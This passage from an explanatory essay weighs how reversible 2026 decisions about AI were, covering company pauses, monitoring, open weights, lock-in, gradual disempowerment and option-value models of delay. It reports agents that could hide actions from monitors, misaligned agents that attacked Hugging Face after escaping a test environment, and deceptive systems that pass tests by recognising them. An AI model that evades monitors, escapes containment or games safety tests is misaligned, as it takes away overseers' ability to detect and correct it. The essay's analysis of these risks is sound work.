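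These cases support the normal-technology view in one respect. OpenAI, a leading company in fierce competition, stopped its most important work twice and cancelled a major product, and it resumed work within weeks. The setbacks were bearable, though OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring system uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

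However, a pause is as easy to reverse as a training run. OpenAI decided both when to stop and when to start again, and outsiders could not check whether its repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but as of October, neither organisation had verified this.

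The speed of the response also matters. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events during the July attack, or about 240 an hour if the attack lasted three days. An hour's delay is far better than a week's, but at that rate it might still allow a couple of hundred actions, which could be enough to steal a key.

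On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause of its own, postponing pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, from November until at least January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, which makes up for some of the lost time, and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. The pause is still in force in December 2026, so nobody can yet say what it achieved.

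### Handing over AI research

As far as outsiders can tell, no company has decided to let AI systems direct AI research, so none of the 2026 cases involved taking back such a decision. Amodei said in November that current models cannot create their successors without human involvement and understanding, but might be able to soon. His company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors.

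A waiting period like this helps keep the decision to use a new model reversible. If staff discover in the second week that the model is deceptive, they can still withdraw it before it has influenced its successor. By the third week, they also have to find out what it has done to the next model's training data and tests. They could delete the successor and start again from an older model, provided they know which one is clean.

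Restoring human direction would also require a company to still employ people who understand the research. A company can reassign research staff quickly. Anthropic, for example, has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The decision to hand over research would probably be easy to reverse on the first day. How long it stays easy depends on how quickly people stop understanding the research and, if the threshold argument is right, on whether they would notice a problem in time.

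### Weights that nobody can recall

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that publishes the weights cannot delete the copies other people have made, and it cannot delete stolen copies either. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

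The permanence of published weights can also be useful. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own computers. The company reconstructed the attack in hours, work that it says would usually take days, and no sensitive data left its systems. No provider could refuse the request or switch the model off, whereas users of Fable 5 had lost their model overnight in June. Users of a model depend on any company or government that can withdraw their access to it.

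Publishing a model's weights is irreversible and therefore unique, but it is momentous only if a great deal depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap between the best closed models and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. If that is right, publishing a model no better than those already public changes very little. Publishing the first model far better at cyberattacks than any public one would be a different kind of decision, because defenders would lose time to prepare even if rivals caught up within months.

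Published models can remain dangerous even after they go out of date and people who want the best tool stop using them. A model that can help someone attack a hospital in 2026 will still be able to help someone attack it in 2030 unless the hospital has improved its defences.

### Chips and buildings

Exporting chips is similar, except that only one owner can use a chip at a time. A government can ban the next shipment, but the chips already abroad will keep working for years. They lose value as newer ones come out, so the effects on competition fade on their own. Models trained on those chips may last longer, especially if somebody publishes the weights.

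Selling chips abroad involves many shipments, and the government can refuse each one. A single shipment is therefore unlikely to be a momentous choice, unless it is large enough to put a rival in the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the US controls on chip exports as a modest intervention that reasonable people can disagree about. They think the controls do much less to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, since people abroad can download models or use them over the internet.

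The decision to build a data centre is easiest to reverse before construction starts. Afterwards the owner can close it, sell the machines or use them for something other than training AI, but will get back only part of the money. Loans and electricity contracts will also give the owner reasons to keep the machines in use. A town that regrets its data centre after five years can, in principle, get the land back, but this will be much harder than refusing planning permission would have been, because by then the town may depend on the taxes.

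### Laws and promises

Governments can also take back decisions about technology after many years. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals hide their communications from the police. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that it imposed export controls, proposed that all encryption have a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

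The government withdrew the controls, but some of their effects lasted much longer. In the 1990s, American companies had to weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad, so web servers and browsers were built to accept the weak version. Many still accepted it in 2015, about fifteen years after the government had relaxed the rules. That year researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which made browsers and servers use the weak encryption so that an eavesdropper could break it. A successful prosecution of the programmer would not have undone the release of his software either, because it had already spread around the world.

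Some government powers are never given up. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about the FBI's surveillance apparatus, and they fear that emergency powers over AI could become permanent too. A legislature can usually repeal a law, but agencies and companies that benefit from it will resist.

Postponing a law also raises the question of whether the decision can be taken back. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the earlier date is still a year away.

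The EU could bring the dates forward again, but it would need another law, and companies would complain that they had planned around the delay. The delay may also permanently exempt some systems. As passed in 2024, the AI Act exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If that exemption moves with the new dates, a company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 may never have to meet the duties for that version.

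Companies can reverse their own promises even more easily. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could restore the old wording at any time, but that would not fully undo the change, because the pledge was meant to be something others could rely on, and others now know the company can drop it.

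Yet nine months later Anthropic postponed its next big training run, though no pledge required it to. Dropping the promise left the company free to pause, but gave rivals and governments one less reason to expect a pause when it would be expensive. Amodei seems to accept this, since he argues in his November essay that only a law can make every company comply.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Some of these reversals were easy because they came early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

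One of his examples was lead in petrol. Oil companies added it to make engines run better, and car makers then designed engines that needed the improved fuel. When people later wanted to remove the lead, they also had to deal with the refineries and millions of cars. Lead had become hard to remove without anyone deciding that it should be, because other people had sensibly adapted to it.

The export controls on Fable 5 illustrate the early side of the dilemma. The model had been out for three days, so few businesses depended on it and the government could act at once. But officials knew little about it. If Anthropic's later tests are accurate, the report that alarmed them described abilities that weaker models already had. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but the example shows why early controls are often based on poor information. If the government had waited three years, it would have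 known far more about the model's risks, but by then hospitals and banks might have built their work around it, and switching it off would have been dangerous.

Officials also imposed the encryption controls without knowing enough about the technology's future. They could foresee that criminals would use encryption, but not how much of the economy would come to depend on it. Collingridge's dilemma therefore doesn't justify banning technologies early, because an early ban may also be a mistake.

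Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people who know little about a technology's effects to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily. For AI, this advice favours hosting a new model on a company's servers for a while before publishing its weights. The company can watch how people use the model and still withdraw it, which makes the dilemma less severe. If the company publishes the weights on the first day, it gives up that control when people know least about the model.

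One limit of his advice is that hosting leaves the power to switch a model off with a company or a government, which may use it badly. The advice also works only if people can see what is going wrong. The dilemma is based on the assumption that people learn more about a technology over time, as they did with lead. But a system that hides its behaviour from its monitors could become indispensable while people learn very little about it.

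"AI decisions" is therefore too broad a class to call momentous or ordinary as a whole. Withdrawing a hosted model for three weeks and publishing the weights of the world's most dangerous model are both AI decisions, but they have almost nothing in common under James's test. The normal-technology view fits most of what happened in 2026, when companies and governments corrected themselves within days or months. The choice-point view needs only one exception to be right. The most likely candidates are publishing a model far ahead of its rivals and handing over AI research, and neither is among the decisions anyone took back in 2026.

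## Can many small decisions add up to one that cannot be undone?

James's test applies to one decision at a time, but a series of small decisions can produce an irreversible change even if each one was easy to take back. Both sides of the AI debate can miss this, because people who hold the choice-point view look for one decisive step and people who hold the normal-technology view are reassured when there isn't one.

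### The railway that nobody voted to close

The economist Alfred Kahn described the problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger train service to Ithaca, a town in New York State. In bad weather the train was the only reliable way in or out, but in good weather people drove, flew or took the bus. Fares did not cover the cost of running the train all year, so the railway ended the service, even though each traveller had only decided how to travel that day.

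Passengers paid only for the journeys they took, not for having a train available in case it snowed. Kahn therefore suggested asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. Suppose the railway was losing $200,000 a year, and 10,000 residents would each have pledged $30 a year more than they spent on fares. The extra $300,000 would have more than covered the loss, so the residents lost a service that was worth more to them than it cost. Kahn asked himself the same question and found that he would have pledged more than he had paid in fares.

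Kahn's general point, quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), is that consumers would not necessarily have voted for the result the market produces by adding up a hundred of their individual choices. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose. Living Economics, summarising his argument, concludes that only governments can offer people the large decision as a whole, but that lobbying or lack of foresight often stops them.

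Many choices about AI are small ones that can add up in this way. A law firm that replaces its trainees with an AI system is deciding about this year's costs, and nobody asks it whether the country should still have experienced lawyers in 2045 who can check what such systems produce.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

Kahn's example shows how people can lose something they value. The economist Brian Arthur showed how chance can determine which of two competing technologies survives, and why the loser may be unable to recover.

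Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive before there is any rule about which side of the road to use. If slightly more drivers happen to keep left, keeping left becomes safer, so others join them until everyone does. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes better for the next person as more people choose it. This can happen because makers learn from experience or because users benefit from one another. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway if its neighbours have the same one.

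In Arthur's model, people choose one at a time between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each person's favourite starts out worth 5 points more to them than the alternative, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value.

At first everyone chooses their favourite, so the difference in adoption rises or falls with each new adopter as if by coin toss. Eventually one technology gets six adopters ahead. If A is ahead, its lead is worth 6 points, which outweighs a 5-point preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on. It takes 36 adopters on average for one technology to gain this lead, and each wins half the time. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would win, but not which.

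The better technology may lose. If the people who prefer A do so by 10 points instead of 5, they switch only once B is 11 ahead. The population as a whole would now be better off with A, but B still wins about 35% of the time (6/17).

The outcome also gets steadily harder to change. When A is six ahead, a subsidy of 2 points is enough to make the next person who prefers B choose B, but when A is 100 ahead, it takes more than 95 points. None of this happens if technologies get no better, or get worse, as more people adopt them. Both then keep a share of the market, and early accidents don't matter.

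*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) contains the best-known version of the model. It adds that rational expectations can make lock-in more likely, because people who expect technology A to win have a reason to choose it now.

### Is harmful lock-in common?

Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people use "lock-in" for very different things. Sometimes it does no harm. Some early clocks ran anticlockwise, for example, but nobody is worse off because clockwise won. Sometimes a choice turns out badly, but people could not have known it would. They think neither case shows that the market failed. In their view, it fails only if people could have known about a better alternative and had a feasible way to get it, and such cases are rare.

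Somebody can usually profit from preventing adopters from settling on the worse technology. In an example of Arthur's, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, so he chooses A, and later adopters do the same. But B improves faster as more people use it, and would be better for everyone once it had more than 30 users. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could pay the first adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such payments, and A's owner only 1,450.

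The economists Margolis and Liebowitz also dispute the standard examples of lock-in. Sony's Betamax video recorders had almost no competition in the United States for nearly two years. VHS machines arrived in 1977, could record for longer, and were outselling Betamax within months. This contradicts the common account that VHS beat a better product because of an early lead. They also reject the claim by Paul David, the historian of factory electrification, that typists are stuck with an inferior keyboard. David in turn accused them of getting the history wrong. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for claims that private markets get locked into inferior products, but add that less is known about what happens outside markets.

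This is a good reason not to assume that every popular AI product has trapped its users, but it is a weaker reply to worries about irreversible change. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether people made an avoidable mistake, whereas James's test is whether they can go back, and a mistake can be permanent even if nobody could have avoided it. Their remedy also works only if someone owns the better option and would profit from its success. Sony owned Betamax, but nobody owns citizens' influence over their government, so nobody can make money by subsidising it.

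Even a locked-in choice may be reversible if someone can decide for everybody. No Swedish driver could safely have switched to driving on the right alone. The government switched all of them in one morning in September 1967, after years of preparation.

### Fifty decisions with a 2% risk

Many small decisions can also be dangerous because one of them is bigger than it looks. Suppose a society makes 50 decisions about AI, each with a 2% chance of preventing later correction. If the decisions are independent, the chance that none of them prevents it is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

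The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the assumption of independence.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one decision closes off correction |
|---|---|
| 50 independent decisions, 2% each | 64% |
| The decisions form five groups of ten, and each group succeeds or fails together | 10% |
| All 50 succeed or fail together | 2% |
| The risk starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each decision | 90% |
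| 2% each, but people reverse nine in ten of the bad decisions before they become permanent | 10% |

Decisions may succeed or fail together because their outcomes have the same cause. For example, if every company uses similar models and safeguards, the safeguards either work nearly everywhere or fail nearly everywhere. This makes it less likely that at least one decision goes badly, but if one does, the others probably do too.

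The risk could rise with each decision if each one leaves people less able to correct the next. Repair leaves them more able to do so, and most of what companies and governments did in 2026 was repair.

Kahn's railway closed because of the combined effect of many journeys by car. No single journey had a 2% chance of closing the line, so the calculation does not apply to it. Making each decision more carefully would not have helped unless someone had also been tracking the total.

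### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small decisions about AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence. Unlike warnings of a sudden seizure of power, their argument does not assume a jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that plots against people.

They start by observing that institutions serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting or by refusing to buy a product, and institutions need people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work.

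Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and a dictator has to avoid orders that his own troops would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army with this income. If AI systems also did the work of police and soldiers, the state would no longer depend on people who could refuse its orders.

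A parallel argument concerns culture. Ideologies that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without healthy human communities to support it.

This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A company hands purchasing decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and its competitors follow to avoid losing business. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so fewer skilled people are available to hire even before AI is ready to do those jobs. Companies that have profited from the change then have more money to lobby for rules that favour it.

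Attempts to repair one institution can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now rely on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first be richer than ever and notice little wrong. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would later outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

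All this could happen slowly, but the argument assumes that AI will eventually do nearly all human work better or more cheaply than people. That is close to strong AGI, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree would not be a normal technology. They can therefore accept much of the reasoning but reject this premise. If AI continues to lack the judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found missing in research agents, institutions will still need people.

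### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios treat society as a passive onlooker. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that worsen the problem but, he says, none that hold it back. In the past, people who lost work to machines organised. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to get limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

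He also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which could redirect or stop its development. He calls this the "social singularity". He does not claim that resistance would succeed. The Luddites' direct effect was short-lived, and he notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because the studios needed writers, but a strike by people who are no longer needed would put no pressure on their employer. Kulveit and colleagues expect surveillance and automated security forces to make protest less effective as well. If both sides are right about the mechanisms, people can resist most effectively early on, when they have lost the least and have the least reason to be angry.

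The comparison with oil states is also open to objection, because Norway has earned large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy. This suggests that institutions that were already strong can survive when a government becomes independent of ordinary taxpayers. But Norway is only a partial test, since it still needs people to run its hospitals and army.

Another reply is that people could keep their power by owning the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that ownership did not protect England's landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Honest AI advisers would not necessarily solve the problem either. An adviser could warn a company's directors that replacing their staff with AI will help weaken democracy, and the directors could agree but replace them anyway because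 their competitors will.

The claim that the loss would be irreversible has the least evidence, because nobody has seen an economy that can do without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to find out whether society is moving towards one, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. If both rose steadily while labour's share of income fell, that would support their argument. Wide use of AI with no change in labour's share would count against it.

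### Drifting through a big decision

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit studied how individuals go through irreversible changes. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. Some decisions are too small for decision theory. A post from Oxford University Press (2021) gives the example of identical boxes of corn flakes in a shop, where deliberating would be silly and you just pick one.

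Ullmann-Margalit defines a big decision as one that transforms the person who makes it and cannot be undone. The person is fully aware of this when she decides, and the alternative she rejected casts a "lingering shadow" over her later life. Ullmann-Margalit calls making such a decision "opting". Marrying and emigrating can be examples.

She contrasts opting with drifting, in which a person takes only ordinary steps and finds out later that together they have transformed her life. Suppose a nurse takes a one-year job abroad. She renews the contract twice, marries a colleague and sends her children to the local school. After fifteen years she has emigrated without ever deciding to, and going back would uproot her family.

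The difference is awareness, which James's definition of a momentous option does not mention. The nurse's emigration may be unique, important and irreversible as a whole, although each renewal of her contract was trivial by his test. Someone who looks only for momentous options will therefore miss drifting, because a person who drifts never faces the large choice.

A big decision can also change the values by which people judge it. The Oxford University Press post also discusses a person who becomes a parent and then values parenthood much more than she did. It is unclear whether her earlier or her later values should count. People who have grown up leaving most decisions to AI might likewise be content with the result. Their contentment would not show that the change was good, but it would mean that few people wanted to reverse it.

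Ullmann-Margalit was writing about private life, where one person takes every step. The nurse could have stopped at any renewal, but when a society drifts, different people take each step, and perhaps none of them could have stopped the rest.

### Who holds the choice?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. James's test is hard to apply to such a risk because it assumes that a particular person faces the choice, as in his example of an invitation to join Nansen's expedition.

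Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to hand management over to AI. A company that does so gains 3 in profit, but each handover costs all ten companies 1 each, because it weakens the institutions they rely on. Handing over therefore gains a company 2 overall, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each gains 3, loses 10 and ends up 7 worse off than if none had.

The choice is not momentous for any one company, because it still loses 9 if it refuses while the other nine go ahead. For the ten together, the choice could have all of James's marks, but they cannot choose as a group without an enforceable agreement or a government that decides for them. An option can thus be momentous for humanity without being available to any person, company or state.

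Governments can sometimes decide for everyone, as Sweden's did for its drivers. But states also compete with each other, and no world government can impose a rule on all of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep people in charge of their armies and economies to fall behind those that do not. They suggest international coordination, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

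A company facing competition can still choose to hold back, as Anthropic did when it postponed its training run. A company far enough ahead of its rivals might be able to make that choice alone.

### More people to correct mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor see the large number of decision-makers as a source of safety. If no single agent can choose the outcome, a mistake by one company or country can't ruin it, and the others remain free to act differently. Jedlička's account of how countries diverge supports this. He contrasts the European Union's strict rules with China's state control and the voluntary approach in the United States, and expects AI to spread at different speeds in each.

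The arithmetic that made 50 decisions look dangerous also supports this reply. Suppose 20 countries each have only a 10% chance of keeping courts, schools and companies that people really run. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one country succeeds is about 88%.

Whether one success is enough depends on the problem. If a single country keeps human judges and its courts work better, others can copy it, and the skills still exist somewhere. But a country that keeps its army under human command is still exposed to a neighbour that does not. For problems like that, one failure can harm everyone. The countries' chances of success are also not independent if competition pushes all 20 in the same direction.

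Correction also depends on people still being able to reverse decisions. In the table above, reversing nine in ten bad decisions in time reduced the risk from 64% to about 10%. If there is a one in five chance that people have already lost the ability to reverse anything, the total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 64%, or about 20%, and most of it comes from the chance that this ability is gone. Adding more companies or governments would hardly reduce that chance if all of them relied on AI systems they could no longer replace.

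## When is it worth waiting, and what can be done meanwhile?

If people can lose the ability to correct a decision about AI, it is often wise to put off any decision that might be final. But waiting has downsides too, some of them permanent, and it helps only if people use the time to learn something. Economists worked out the basic trade-off in the 1970s while studying decisions about wild land.

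### What an open choice is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to decide whether to develop land when nobody yet knows what it is worth undeveloped. Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version, with two periods. A planner can permanently develop the land now, or leave it alone and choose again in the second period, when she will know what it is worth undeveloped.

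The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it does not. Leaving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. Suppose both cases are equally likely. If a planner decides today whether to clear the forest later, she will choose to preserve it and can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. If she waits to decide until she knows what the forest contains, she will preserve it if it is valuable and clear it if not, so she can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140.

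The extra 40 is the option value, or what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. In general, it is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where D and P are the values of developing and preserving in the second period, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the planner expects if she finds out and then chooses, and the second is what she expects if she chooses on the averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it and keep to her old plan. It also does not depend on her disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, simply used the averages.

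He also states the condition that matters most for AI. The option to postpone has value only because the planner learns something by waiting.

### A project that might be dangerous

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe project gains 100, and a dangerous one loses some amount *L*. Waiting loses 5 but reveals whether the project is dangerous.

Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × *L*, or 90 − 0.1*L*. Someone who waits goes ahead only if the project is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85. Waiting is therefore better if *L* is more than 50, which is half the possible gain, even though the project is probably safe.

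Small changes to the example can move that threshold a long way.

| Change to the example | Value of waiting | When waiting beats going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | *L* above 50 |
| The wait exposes only half of dangerous projects | 85 − 0.05*L* | *L* above 100 |
| The wait teaches nothing | 85 − 0.1*L* | Never |
| The opportunity has a 20% chance of lapsing | 67 | *L* above 230 |
| A rival has a 20% chance of going ahead first | 67 − 0.02*L* | *L* above about 290 |
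| A rival has a 50% chance of going ahead first | 40 − 0.05*L* | *L* above 1,000 |

If people learn nothing by waiting, they end up 5 worse off whatever they do next. Abandoning the project is still the best course if *L* is more than 900, but they could do that today.

In the last two rows, the rival takes the whole gain and exposes everyone to the same danger. Waiting is then worth much less because it no longer prevents the harm. These rows also assume that the rival ignores what you do. If your waiting makes the rival more willing to wait, the threshold falls again. Much of the argument about AI and China is about whether waiting would have that effect.

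### When the wait does permanent damage too

Arrow and Fisher's result favours leaving the forest alone because only clearing it is permanent. The OECD chapter points out that climate policy is different because governments can neither recover the money they spend on cutting emissions nor reverse the warming that happens while they wait for better science.

Suppose, in the same example, that waiting carries a 5% chance of an irreversible loss of *M* that going ahead at once would have prevented. Waiting is now worth 85 − 0.05*M*, so it is better only if *L* is more than 50 + 0.5*M*. If *M* is as large as *L*, waiting is better when *L* is above 100. If *M* is twice as large as *L*, waiting is never better. When both courses can do permanent damage, irreversibility alone is not a general reason to delay, and people have to compare the sizes and probabilities of the two losses.

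The effect of waiting also depends on who waits. A company keeps its options open by postponing a handover of its AI research, but a government that postpones a law about such handovers may lose the chance to decide.

The option value itself may be small next to these larger questions. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary disputes about value, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

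### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that waiting for superintelligence does permanent damage of this kind. He compares building it to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

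He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people have left, the limit would be one in three.

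People could also launch transformative AI later, once it is safer. In Bostrom's model of timing, safety research reduces the risk every year while people keep dying of other causes. The model favours an early launch if safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Longer delays make sense in between. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and progress is sluggish.

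Bostrom assumes a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which gives people 40 more years on average. Suppose another year of research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 80% to about 83% (0.975 × 0.85), so it is worth waiting the year. If the research would only cut the risk from 4% to 3%, the chance would fall from 96% to 94.6%, so it is better to launch now.

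But assuming a constant 2.5% annual risk of death exaggerates the harm of a short delay. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people are not yet old. At 0.8%, even the reduction from 4% to 3% is just worth a year's wait, since the chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 96% to 96.2%. This assumption matters less over several decades, because today's young adults would be old by then.

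Changing Bostrom's other assumptions can favour either an earlier or a later launch. Caring less about the distant future favours a later launch if superintelligence only makes lives longer, but an earlier one if it also makes them much better. If ordinary medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, people could wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would live to see it.

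### Tests instead of a date

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the system itself. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

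He does not think anyone should fix the length of the pause beforehand. In one version of the model, the system's risk is unknown at first and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Developers test the system repeatedly, and if its risk is *r*, it fails each test with probability *r*. A single pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, even if nobody has improved the system, because a very dangerous one would probably have failed. The best policy is to launch early after several passes and keep waiting after failures.

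That policy needs tests that dangerous systems fail. A deceptive system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass as often as a safe one, and we would learn nothing by waiting. The policy also needs people willing to act on a failure, as Bostrom acknowledges.

In these models, the catastrophe comes from the launch, although Bostrom allows that the world could become more dangerous just before it. The July intrusion at Hugging Face started inside an OpenAI test environment. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, studying it during a pause would also be dangerous, and there would be less reason to reach that stage quickly.

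*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In his preface to the forum version, Bostrom warns that anyone who wants the best date overall would have to consider other important factors. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could in theory be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. So the 97% is a limit for people who care only about those now alive, and even they may disagree. In the model, older people should want an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait. But Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who gave his age as 58, finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

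### "An extra year or two"

Amodei (2026) asked for slower development in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

Amodei's argument meets Fisher's condition. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people proposed one, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone competently or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers would learn much more from a year's delay now than they would have in 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants companies to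 use the time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, learn to see what happens inside models, and test them better.

He also had a reason not to delay it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

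Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, which is the problem of the rival in the table. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent model theft, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

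In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, disagrees with Amodei about how long the lessons will take. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Lifland therefore thinks waiting might change China's decision, while Amodei mainly wants a lead large enough for the United States to be able to wait.

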